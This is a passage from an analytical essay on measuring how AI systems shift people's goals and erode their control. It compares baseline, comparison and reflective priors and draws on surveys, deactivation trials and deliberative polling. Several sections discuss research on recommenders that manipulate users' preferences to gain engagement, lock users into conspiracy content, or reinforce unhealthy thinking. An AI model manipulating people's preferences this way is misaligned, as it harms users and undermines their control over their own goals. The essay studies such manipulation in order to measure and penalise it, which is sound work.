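The philosopher Martha Nussbaum worries that women who live with deprivation may come to accept it and report that they are satisfied. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she therefore proposes a list of ten capabilities that people should have regardless of what they currently want. One is being able to take an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life, which covers goal A and arguably goal C. Another is being able to play and enjoy recreation, which covers goal B. Nussbaum wants everyone to have a minimum of each capability, and she doesn't allow a surplus of one to make up for a shortage of another. On her view, the residents' excellent entertainment can't make up for their 0.3 chance of influencing the town's services if that chance is below the minimum.

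A capability is something a person is able to do, whether or not she does it. On Nussbaum's view, a resident who could influence the council but prefers to watch films has lost no capability. The town fails the capability test because attainment of A and C fell from 0.6 to 0.3, and it would have failed even if nobody's goals had changed. If attainment had stayed at 0.6, the town would have passed even if the same 500 residents had lost interest in politics.

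The test is hard for an influencer to manipulate because it doesn't depend on anyone's reported goals. The drawback is that somebody has to write the list. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that deciding which influence is harmful, neutral or beneficial will be politically fraught in any realistic setting. Someone who finds local politics a chore could reasonably ask why Nussbaum's opinion of it should count for more than her own wish to give it up.

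### When the tests disagree

Suppose that the analyst surveyed the same 1,000 residents both times, and that every change was a move to entertainment, with 250 people coming from each of the civic goals. She decides which moves count as distortions and puts those residents back on their old goals when she calculates the weights. If d is the share of all residents whose moves she reverses, the score after the handover is

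M = 0.72 − 0.6d.

This equals the original 0.60 when d is 0.2, so whether measured control rose or fell depends on whether she counts more than 200 of the 500 moves as distortions.

Suppose 350 of the 500 people did not know that the system affected their interest in the council, but only 150 object when they find out. The company's bonus rose with every move, and all 500 moved away from a goal whose attainment had halved.

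| Test | Moves that count as distortions | Control score |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and resistance | 350 | 0.51 |
| Endorsement | 150 | 0.63 |
| Gain to the influencer | 500 | 0.42 |
| Independent value | 500 | 0.42 |

The endorsement test shows a slight rise in control since before the handover, but the other three tests show a fall. If everyone who objects to the influence was among those who hadn't noticed it, the openness and endorsement tests give different results for 200 residents, who didn't know about it but don't mind it.

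People often excuse influence of this kind. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation, where registrations rise greatly when the form makes donating the default. The default works through inertia rather than argument, and many people are still glad of it. But the form doesn't keep shaping donors' opinions of the policy for years, as an entertainment system might. The 200 residents' approval is therefore weaker evidence than a donor's would be. It would be more convincing if they still approved after several months without the system.

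Openness and resistance seem the best starting point for a measure of control, because being able to notice and stop an influence on one's goals is itself a form of control. The test must also cover residents who gave up on the council because it stopped answering them. Nobody deceived them, and they may sincerely say they are happier now. Their change of goals should still count against control if they would return to their old goals once the council started listening again. Otherwise the measure would rate the handover more favorably because it discouraged them.

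Some residents would pass even with this supplement. They know what the system does, have spent time without it, and have had a real chance to influence the council again, and they still prefer a good film. The analyst has no good reason to go back to using these residents' old goals. The weights should reflect their new goals, however much the company gained from the new goals.

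## Fixing the prior to a baseline

Sorting residents' changes of goals one by one takes evidence that an analyst will rarely have. A cruder repair does without it: she runs one survey and never updates the weights. A baseline prior is an elicited prior fixed at a past date, and with it the control score in year t is

M₀(t) = Σ P₀(g) × V_t(g),

where P₀ comes from the old survey and V_t describes what people can attain now. In the town, the weights from before the handover give a fall from 0.60 to 0.42.

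The company can no longer earn its bonus just by persuading residents to want films, because the weights don't depend on what residents currently want. The complaints office adds 0.08 to the score however many residents have lost interest in the council. With the weights from the second survey, it would add only 0.03. Price statisticians who hold tastes fixed use the same idea, but they have detailed household budgets, while records of what people want from life are much less detailed.

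### Building the baseline from old surveys

Two long-running surveys are the obvious sources for a baseline. The World Values Survey has collected the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, by the Policy Institute at King's. The University of Chicago's General Social Survey has asked Americans for their opinions every year or two since 1972.

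The World Values Survey has one question that comes close to eliciting a goal prior. Interviewers show people a card with four aims for their country over the next ten years and ask which is most important. IHSN's *Aims of country* (2021), a catalogue entry for the survey's fifth wave, lists 83,975 responses. The shares of first choices sum to 1, so they could serve directly as weights. One of the aims, giving people more say in their jobs and communities, resembles goal A. The others are economic growth, strong defence forces, and more beautiful cities and countryside. The card has no option for someone whose main wish is to see a doctor sooner or to have more time with her children.

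The General Social Survey covers far more topics. *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) summarises 504 attitudes that the survey measured at least three times over at least ten years, including 77 about government, 41 about race and 29 about religion. But these are attitudes, and a person can approve of any number of things at once. To get weights, the analyst might divide the support for each item by the total support for all items. Something that everybody mildly favours would then weigh twice as much as something for which half the population would make great sacrifices.

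Even a long series may not measure the same thing throughout. From 2006 to 2018, the General Social Survey omitted the word "should" from its question on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and Rosenfeld reports that nobody noticed until 2020. Interviewers were in effect asking whether couples have that right, which has been a question about the law since the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. The World Values Survey relied mainly on face-to-face interviews for decades, but its *Trend File WVS1-7* lists web and telephone interviews for the United States in the 2017–2022 wave. People may answer a web survey differently from an interviewer in person.

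### Choosing the date

A new survey could ask better questions, but its respondents would already have lived with feeds and chatbots for years. The survey's date affects the score even in the town example. If an older survey, from before residents had social media, gave entertainment a weight of 0.1, the score after the handover would be 0.36 instead of 0.42.

The right figure depends on which AI systems' influence the analyst wants to measure. For chatbots, she can choose a date shortly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Feeds had already influenced people by then, but that influence can count as part of the baseline. If she wants to measure every AI system that selects what people see, she has to go back to the 2000s and accept goals that are nearly twenty years old. The World Values Survey's seventh wave was the last to take place mostly before ChatGPT's release, and the eighth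 began in January 2024.

She should also commit to a baseline date before calculating any scores. Otherwise, anyone with a stake in the result can search the old surveys for a year that gives the result they want.

### Later goals and later people

Nobody could want to change the rules of AI services before those services existed, so a baseline survey taken that early would have omitted goal C. Residents would have chosen between A and B only. If they had split 400 to 200, the weights would be two-thirds and one-third, and the score after the handover would be 0.50. The measured fall would be 0.10 instead of 0.18, because the analyst would have left out one of the two goals whose attainment halved.

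Wording goals broadly helps, because goal C could then count as a new case of an old goal. People wanted a say in the rules of organisations that make decisions about them long before those organisations used AI. But the analyst then has to decide what the old goal means under new conditions, which brings present-day judgement back into the measure. Obsolete goals cause the opposite problem. A baseline from 1970 might give some weight to getting a telephone line installed within a month, which would permanently inflate the score.

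The population changes too. If newcomers replace 2% of residents each year, about a third of the population after twenty years will have arrived since the baseline survey. This turnover can change a town's goals even if nobody changes their mind. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives an example from the General Social Survey. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries. The share was 55% among those born before 1928 and 25% among those aged 26 or younger. By 2019 only a quarter of Americans favoured a ban, though opinion within each of these generations had hardly moved. A baseline from 1972 would still have included the wishes of people who had since died.

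If the analyst added each new generation's answers to the baseline as it reached adulthood, an AI system that had influenced those people as teenagers would also influence the updated baseline. They are the people whose goals it might have affected for longest, because attitudes tend to settle in the transition to adulthood and stay fairly consistent afterwards, as Rosenfeld notes in *Moving a Mountain*.

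### Thirty years of opinion on same-sex marriage

People also change their minds, and Americans did so quickly on same-sex marriage. Gallup (2026) has asked since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages.

| Survey | Should be valid | Should not be valid |
|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 27% | 68% |
| May 2004 | 42% | 55% |
| May 2011 | 53% | 45% |
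| May 2015 | 60% | 37% |
| May 2022 | 71% | 28% |
| May 2026 | 65% | 32% |

We can treat recognition and non-recognition as two goals and weight them by these shares, leaving out people with no opinion. In 1996 no state allowed same-sex couples to marry, so the attainment of recognition was roughly 0, that of non-recognition was roughly 1, and the score was 0.72. Since 2015 the attainments have been reversed. The score is now 0.28 with the 1996 weights and 0.67 with the 2026 weights. A prior frozen in 1996 would therefore show a large drop in human control because the law came to match what most people want.

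*Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) reviews evidence that people with close gay or lesbian friends or relatives are more likely to support same-sex marriage, even after accounting for religion and ideology. It also cautions that contact may not be the cause, since gay people may come out mainly to those they expect to be accepting. But if knowing someone gay did change many minds, few people would describe that change as a loss of control over their lives, and a measure of control ought to allow that kind of influence.

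Most opinions change much more slowly. Using only the original wording, Rosenfeld estimates that support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.67 percentage points a year from 1988 to 2022, while the 504 attitudes moved by an average of 0.34 points a year in either direction. These rates describe attitudes rather than weights on goals, but they give a rough idea of how long a baseline might stay accurate. If the weight on entertainment rose by 0.34 points a year for reasons unrelated to AI, a ten-year-old baseline would make the town's score about 0.02 too low. At 1.67 points a year, the score would be 0.10 too low. A baseline that old may be good enough for most goals but badly wrong for a few, and the analyst can't know in advance which ones.

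A single survey is also an unreliable baseline. In 2004, support in Gallup's polls was 33% in early March, 42% in May and 32% in July. In May alone, the question came after others about gay and lesbian rights and relations, and its wording was also slightly different. Averaging several surveys from around the chosen date would be safer.

### Serving the goals people used to have

Freezing becomes riskier when an AI system acts on the old goals instead of merely being scored against them. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a system with an "initial reward" objective judges every step by the preferences that a person had at the start:

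maximise the expected sum of R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) over all steps,

where θ₀ is the person's initial cognitive state, s_t is the state of the world at step t and a_t is the system's action. Later preferences never enter the sum, so it seems that the system has no reason to influence them.

Whether this approach protects Bob, the man whom a feed can turn into a conspiracy theorist, depends on his preferences at the start. If he still has his original preferences, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, his initial ratings favour exposure, so the system keeps feeding him conspiracy theories. If he recovered and wanted no more of them, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages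 those patterns after he might have begun to question them. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more of the same.

The same objective can push people away from the preferences it starts with, as it does with Derek, the would-be poet. By his initial preferences, the best policy is to motivate him to become a poet and then to remain one. Once he is a poet, his preferences change and he rates each step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his initial preferences favor it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the later dissatisfaction in such examples can be made arbitrarily large.

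A control score with frozen weights rewards attainment instead of a person's ratings, but it can still reward a company for talking people out of a goal or for keeping them in it. Suppose the council can grant 60 requests a month about how it runs services, and 200 residents make one, so each has a 0.3 chance of success. If the company talks 100 of them out of asking, the remaining 100 each have a 0.6 chance, and the score rises from 0.42 to 0.54, even though the council grants no more requests than before and fewer residents want what the old weights value. For goals that get easier when more people pursue them, such as collecting signatures for a petition, the company would gain by keeping residents in civic politics, including those who sincerely want to leave.

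To block this route, the analyst could calculate each attainment as if everyone else still had their baseline goals. But her figures would then describe a hypothetical town, and residents might reasonably question why their council's bonus payments depend on them. A slower kind of lock-in would also remain. A company with a frozen target will spend its money on the old goals, so residents with new goals will find them harder to attain and may give them up.

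### What people would want without the AI systems

A comparison prior is an estimate of the goals people would hold today without the AI influence in question. Suppose entertainment would have reached a weight of 0.3 in the town even without the entertainment system, perhaps because many residents had retired and had more free evenings. The other two goals would have 0.35 each, and the score after the handover would be

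0.35 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.48.

Measured control now falls by 0.12 instead of 0.18. The analyst attributes 400 of the net shift of 500 residents towards entertainment to the system and accepts the other 100 as change that would have happened anyway. The comparison prior avoids the main drawbacks of a frozen prior because its weights can reflect new residents, new goals and ordinary changes of mind.

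Fixing the prior to a baseline still excludes any improvement an AI system makes to people's goals. If a resident learned from a chatbot that she could challenge a council decision, and came to care about doing so, this method would remove her new goal from the weights. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this objection to judging a system by the preferences people would develop if it did nothing. They add that a system judged this way can still influence people in ways they will regret. Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system would push him into poetry just as before.

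### Estimating the comparison prior

An analyst can't survey the residents of a hypothetical town, so they have to find real people who resemble those residents. The best way is a randomised holdout, in which a company withholds a system from a randomly chosen group. The share of that group choosing each goal is then the comparison prior. If 300 out of 1,000 people in the holdout chose entertainment, the score would be 0.48, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about 0.02.

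A holdout can withhold only part of what a system shows people. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the 2020 US election, they removed political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen group on each platform. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarization, participation or turnout. Participants kept the rest of their feeds, so the comparison measures the effect of the advertisements but not of the algorithm that chose everything else.

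Deactivation trials remove much more. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week so that both groups had some experience of deactivation. The comparison therefore covers the other five weeks, when about 15 to 20% of the six-week group used the platform on a given day, against roughly 90% of the one-week group. The researchers corrected for this incomplete compliance to estimate the effect of not using the platform at all.

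Leaving Facebook lowered an index of political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.090, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Polarization on political issues changed by less than 0.04 standard deviations, if at all. Hostility towards the other party fell by 0.031 after people left Facebook, equal to about a year and a half of its average growth since 1978, but the result wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. A trial before the 2018 midterm elections had found a significant fall of 0.10 in polarization on issues. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook made less difference in 2020 because people heard so much about politics from other sources. The effect of an AI system may also depend on the year it is measured.

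The trial can't supply a comparison prior because none of its eight main outcomes was a ranking of goals. But people took less part in politics without Facebook, which is a reason not to assume which way such a prior would differ from the current one. An analyst who expected civic goals to recover once people left their feeds might find the opposite, although people may sign fewer petitions simply because they see fewer, not because their goals have changed.

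The trial also illustrates how hard it is to remove an influence. People who left Facebook spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social media apps and 2 more on Instagram, while those who stayed spent about 43 minutes a day on Facebook. Leaving Instagram added 8 minutes a day on other social apps, about half the time its users spent on Instagram. People who leave one feed partly replace it with others, and a resident without the town's entertainment system might buy a competitor's instead.

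If nobody has run an experiment, a staggered rollout may be the best alternative. Suppose the system reaches the east of the town two years before the west, and over those two years the weight on entertainment rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in the east and from 0.2 to 0.3 in the west. The analyst can use the west's 0.3 as the baseline if the two halves would have changed equally without the system. She can check whether their goals changed similarly in earlier years, but companies often launch first where they expect the most demand, which may be where interest in entertainment was already growing.

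People who rarely use AI systems are easier to find, but they differ from other people in many ways, so the analyst should use the change in their goals rather than the level. Suppose the few residents without the entertainment system are mostly keen gardeners, whose weight on entertainment was 0.1 in the first survey and is 0.2 in the second. The analyst would add their increase of 0.1 to the town's original 0.2, which gives a weight of 0.3 and a score of 0.48. Using the gardeners' current weight instead would give a score of 0.42. This method assumes that whatever affected the gardeners would have affected everyone else by the same amount.

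### Simulating a recommender that has no aim

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to estimate, before a company deploys a recommender system, how it would change people's preferences. Ideally, they would know how preferences would evolve if people could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can collect data on that, so they approximate it with a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

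The method starts with records of what past recommenders showed users and what the users chose. A neural network estimates each user's current preferences from her history. A separate formula, which the researchers have to assume, converts these preferences into choice probabilities, with higher probabilities for items the user values more. Training adjusts the network until the estimated preferences predict the users' recorded choices. To simulate a different recommender, the researchers draw a list of items from it, use the model to simulate the user's choice, add that choice to her history and estimate her preferences again. Repeating these steps with randomly drawn lists gives the natural shift.

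They tested this on 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long. Simulated users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those preferences. The table shows total engagement for three recommenders, judged by users' current preferences, their initial preferences and their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would have had with random recommendations. The long-horizon recommenders were trained by reinforcement learning, and the penalised one also had to do well by the initial and natural preferences.

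| Preferences used to judge | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender has the highest total when scored by current preferences and the lowest when scored by the other two measures. Similarly, the handover looks good under the town's current prior and bad under the others. The penalty reduced engagement, as scored by current preferences, by about 30% and greatly improved the other two totals.

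Those figures use the simulation's true preferences, which nobody would have for real users. When Carroll and colleagues used their trained model instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one overall. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's total by natural preferences as 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. An estimate that far off could help a company choose between two versions of a system and still be useless for deciding whether people had lost control.

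Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would manipulate users, and that real preferences are more complicated. Random recommendations aren't neutral. If nine-tenths of the films in the town's library are thrillers, a random selection will be mostly thrillers, and residents may come to like them. The preferences in the model determine what someone picks next from a list, so the method would need much more work to estimate whether a resident wants a say in running the town.

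### When everyone is exposed

All these methods need people whom the AI system has not influenced, and as the system spreads, even those who never use it live among people who do. In the town, the system raises the weight on entertainment from 0.3 to 0.7. If a fraction s of that difference also reaches the holdout group, its weight is 0.3 + 0.4s, and the estimated score is

M = 0.48 + 0.24s.

When s is 0.5, the score is 0.60 and the loss disappears. When s is 1, the holdout group has the same goals as everyone else, so the comparison prior is the current prior. Allcott and colleagues note a related limit of their trial, which paid individuals to leave Facebook and so couldn't show how shutting it down for everyone might change what the media cover and how people get information. Some people may also react against the fashion and care more about the council because their neighbours don't.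 In that case, s would be negative and the estimated score too low.

The people who agree to go without a system also become less typical. Allcott and colleagues invited 10.6 million Facebook users. Of the 673,388 who clicked on the invitation, 52,821 agreed to join and were willing to deactivate, and the final sample was about one in 530 of those invited. It overrepresented liberals and people engaged with civic content, which the researchers corrected by weighting. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as how much a person would miss the platform. The users whose goals Facebook has changed most may be the ones who wouldn't leave it for $150. Once AI systems are part of most jobs, schools and public services, a volunteer might have to give up much more than a social media account.

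Short deactivation trials also measure the effect of stopping, whereas the comparison prior needs the effect of never having started. The two can differ a lot, as the experiment on X's feed suggested. A resident who has had the entertainment system for ten years won't regain her old interest in the council after five weeks without it. If a trial finds no change in goals after five weeks, that could still mean the system has changed them permanently.

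A small holdout that started before a system spread and continued for years would solve the problem of duration, though its members would still have neighbours who used the system. Where nobody set one up in time, the analyst can only take the last survey from before the system and extend the earlier trend. Support for same-sex marriage shows how badly this can work. It rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022, or about 1.7 points a year, and continuing the line from 71% in 2022 gives 78% for 2026 and over 100% by 2040. The actual figure for 2026 was 65%. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows that most of the recent decline is among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%, while Democrats' support did not change. Gallup connects the decline with conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. The trend was therefore a poor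 guide to what people would have wanted without chatbots, and an analyst who relied on it might mistake the 13-point gap for their influence, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

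## Asking for goals under reflection

Once everybody has lived with an AI system for years, an analyst has no unaffected group to survey. But residents may still be able to examine their own goals and drop the ones they don't stand by. A reflective prior relies on this ability. It is a goal prior that the analyst either elicits from people after informed and careful reflection, or infers by estimating what goals they would have after such reflection.

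Suppose 1,000 residents of the town learn how the council, the entertainment company and the AI services work, hear arguments about them, and then each name the goal they most want. The civic goals (A and C) get 300 votes each, and entertainment (B) gets 400. The score after the handover is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54.

Measured control has fallen by 0.06, which is a third of the fall calculated with the weights from before the handover. Compared with the second survey, 300 more residents want one of the civic goals, but entertainment still has 200 more supporters than it had at the start. Those 200 would not have been counted if we had used the frozen survey, and the loss of control would not have shown up in the second survey.

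The analyst could get these weights by working out what an idealised version of each resident would want, or by bringing real residents together, helping them reflect and asking them. Philosophers have mostly written about idealised people, while political scientists have run experiments with real ones.

### What an ideal adviser would want

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, an adviser who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and no flaws in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On this account, a person's good is what such an adviser would want him to want in his actual situation,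 which may differ from what the adviser wants for himself.

Michael Smith gives a similar account of reasons in *The Moral Problem* (1994). A person has reason to do what a fully rational version of herself would want her to do. That version has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires she has revised until they form a coherent whole. The rational version's advice also takes account of the person's actual condition. Smith borrows the example of a squash player who has just lost badly and feels like hitting his opponent with the racket. A calm version of the player would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the furious one to leave the court, because he might lose control if he got close.

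Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires for the same circumstances, whereas Railton allows one person's good to differ from another's. If Smith is right, the town's split of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 is a sign that residents' circumstances differ or that they haven't finished reflecting. On Railton's view, the split could remain even after they finish reflecting.

The advisers can distort the control score because they take circumstances into account. A resident's adviser knows that attempts to influence the town's services now succeed only three times in ten, and might advise her to want a good film instead. If every adviser reasoned this way, all the weight would go to entertainment, and the score would be 0.9 because the council had become so hard to influence. The fox's adviser would likewise tell him to forget the grapes. To avoid this, the analyst should ask which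 goal the adviser would most want the resident to be able to attain if all goals were equally easy. Surveys of real people need the same wording, because respondents may take "what do you want most?" to mean "what are you going to try for?".

### Extrapolating everybody's wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a future superintelligent AI should aim at. In his first example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help him should give him that box. Yudkowsky extends this from factual mistakes to people's characters. The AI should act on the wishes we would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

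He names three ways the extrapolation might be unreliable. "Spread" means it could come out differently each time, "muddle" means a person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Distance would be a useful warning in the town, because the analyst should suspect the extrapolation if an extrapolated resident cares about nothing but films and the actual resident can't follow why.

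Coherent extrapolated volition is hard to use as a goal prior because it looks for what people's wishes have in common, while a goal prior has to record how their goals differ. The AI is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. To build a prior, the analyst would need to extrapolate each resident's wishes many times, count how often each goal came first, and average the results over the town. Nobody can do this today, and the most likely tool for predicting how 1,000 people would reflect is another AI system.

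Carroll and colleagues class extrapolated volition as a "privileged reward", which judges everything by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct. The formula is the same as for initial reward, with a privileged cognitive state θ* in place of θ₀. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the designer picks preferences that lead to good behaviour, but picking them is a moral choice that can't be derived from the formal model. Pursuing the right preferences can also push a person away from them, as happened to Derek, the would-be poet. With privileged weights in the control score, the town's company would gain little by making residents keener on films from day to day and would instead have reason to influence whoever estimates the weights.

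In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that extrapolation treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI has to guess by watching and simulating them. They would rather ask people what they care about and record the answers in a form anyone can inspect.

### Whether there is an answer to find

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that one adviser could know enough. Some lives have to be lived before anyone can judge them, and living one can keep the adviser from knowing what another is like. For example, an Amish woman may not know what other lives her society offers. An adviser who remembers a career in the city can't experience her life as she does, because not knowing the alternatives is part of it. He could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the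 end, but it isn't clear why anyone should trust his reaction to so many memories at once. A resident's adviser would face the same difficulty in comparing ten years of council work with ten years of absorbing evenings at home.

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson defend extrapolated volition against objections like Sobel's. They argue that Sobel criticizes a definition of what is good for someone, while Yudkowsky proposes a method for finding it out, which can be useful without being perfect. They also suggest a parliament of possible advisers with different experiences, so that no single mind has to hold them all. This seems a fair reply to Sobel. However, somebody would have to decide how many seats the council veterans and the film lovers each get, which is close to choosing the weights directly.

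A related worry is that several reasonable idealisations could lead the same person to different values, and nothing in her present attitudes would determine which one counts. Carlsmith (2021) concludes in *On the limits of idealized values* that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions and have to take an active part in creating themselves. In the town, advisers who lived through the civic years first might end up giving entertainment a weight of 0.2, while those who lived through them last might give it 0.6. The scores would be 0.42 and 0.66, so control would have fallen under one procedure and risen under the other.

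This is less damaging when the procedures differ only a little. The score returns to 0.60 when the weight on entertainment is 0.5. If every procedure that residents accept as fair leaves the weight below 0.5, control has fallen under all of them and the analyst doesn't have to choose. If some leave it above 0.5 and others below, reflection hasn't settled whether control has fallen, and averaging the results would only hide that.

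Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a more basic objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticise economists who assume that everyone has a rational inner self with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that causes mistakes. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner self. For example, a cafeteria customer might pick cake if it is at the front of the counter but not if it is at the back. Even with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, he may still feel more like cake when he sees it first. This isn't an error of reasoning, so correcting such errors can't reveal whether he truly prefers cake.

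A resident might similarly want to watch a film when she is at home on the sofa and want a say in local affairs when she is at a public meeting, without being mistaken in either case. But some mistakes are easy to identify without a theory of the inner self. If she has lost interest in the council because she thinks it abolished public meetings, when it only moved them to Thursdays, the analyst can correct her and ask again. Her new answer doesn't have to be a preference she held all along. The analyst can present it as what an informed resident says under certain conditions, as long as the analyst describes those conditions, which is easier to do with real people than with imaginary advisers.

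### A weekend of deliberation

The political scientist James Fishkin introduced Deliberative Polling in the 1990s to find out what the public would think about an issue after considering it under good conditions. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe the usual steps in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. Organisers poll a sample that is as close to random as they can manage. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, question experts, and talk in small groups whose moderators keep their own opinions to themselves. Afterwards, they take the poll again. Organisers don't ask them to reach a consensus, which suits a goal prior because the analyst wants the whole spread of goals, not a joint decision.

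America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together in 2019 to deliberate on five national issues over a long weekend. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared them with a control group that answered the same questions without deliberating. Participants rated 49 policy proposals, and Democrats and Republicans began extremely far apart on 26 of them. According to Stanford News (2021), the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26, significantly so on 19. An essay in Persuasion claims significant depolarisation on all 26, especially among people who started at the extremes. The two counts may measure different things, but even the more cautious one shows a large change for one weekend.

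How long the change lasts is less clear. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants eventually returned to their old views, though they were more likely in the long run to take part in civil society. The essay in Persuasion reports that participants, unlike the control group, voted in the 2020 presidential election overwhelmingly in line with the views they held after the weekend. Both could be true, because a vote depends on many opinions and on how much a person cares about each.

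Like the attitudes in the General Social Survey, these ratings aren't weights, and they concern national policy rather than people's own lives. To get weights, the analyst would ask each person to divide 100 points among the goals on the list before the weekend, after it and some months later. Participants should answer in private, because few people would want to tell a room of engaged citizens how much they value entertainment. With 500 participants and an average weight of 0.4 on entertainment, the score of 0.54 would have a margin of sampling error of about 0.03 if everyone put all their points on one goal. The true margin would be somewhat wider because members of a discussion group influence one another.

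The weekend itself may also favour some goals. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, attribute later differences in voting to greater political engagement among those who deliberated. This is a problem for the town's analyst because political engagement is very close to goal A. Residents who spend two days putting questions to experts might become keener on local politics regardless of the arguments they heard. To check, she could invite a second group to an equally sociable weekend about the town's birds and ask the same question about goals. If the weight on entertainment fell as much in that group, the arguments would not be the cause.

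### Mediators and interviewers made of software

The Habermas Machine is a system of language models from Google DeepMind that writes statements a divided group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many candidate statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The members then rank the best candidates themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and vote again on revised versions.

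Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by training one member of each group as a mediator and offering a generous bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Positions within groups also moved closer together during mediated deliberation, but not when people just exchanged opinions.

The machine produces a text, and an analyst who infers goal weights from it could get them wrong. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine at first represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, but gave minority views too much weight after processing the criticisms. Suppose three members of a group most want entertainment and two want a say in services. A statement that treats both aims as equally important suggests a weight of 0.5 on entertainment instead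 of 0.6. Giving a minority extra weight may be sensible in a compromise, but the goal prior should count each person once. The analyst would do better to use the machine only for the discussion and have each member privately divide points among the goals at the end.

Klingefjord and colleagues ask about values more directly. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 interview them about how a chatbot should respond to a hard question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" that the participant could edit until it seemed right. 97% of participants got a card.

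GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89%) considered their own value's position relative to its neighbours fair. Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. Each value's score is the share of time someone would spend there if they followed the arrows and occasionally jumped to a random value.

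PageRank scores sum to 1, as a goal prior must, but they measure how wise people consider a goal, not how many hold it. Suppose most residents of the town judge that moving from entertainment (B) to either civic goal (A or C) is a gain in wisdom. The graph then has one arrow from B to A and another from B to C. With the usual settings, A, B and C score 0.37, 0.26 and 0.37, and using these scores as weights gives a control score of 0.46. If an arrow requires only a majority, the scores are the same whether 51% or 99% of residents agree, and even if everybody still wants entertainment most. The cards also describe how a chatbot should treat somebody else. An analyst could borrow the interviews, which seem good at getting past slogans, but she would have to ask about residents' own lives and then have them divide the points.

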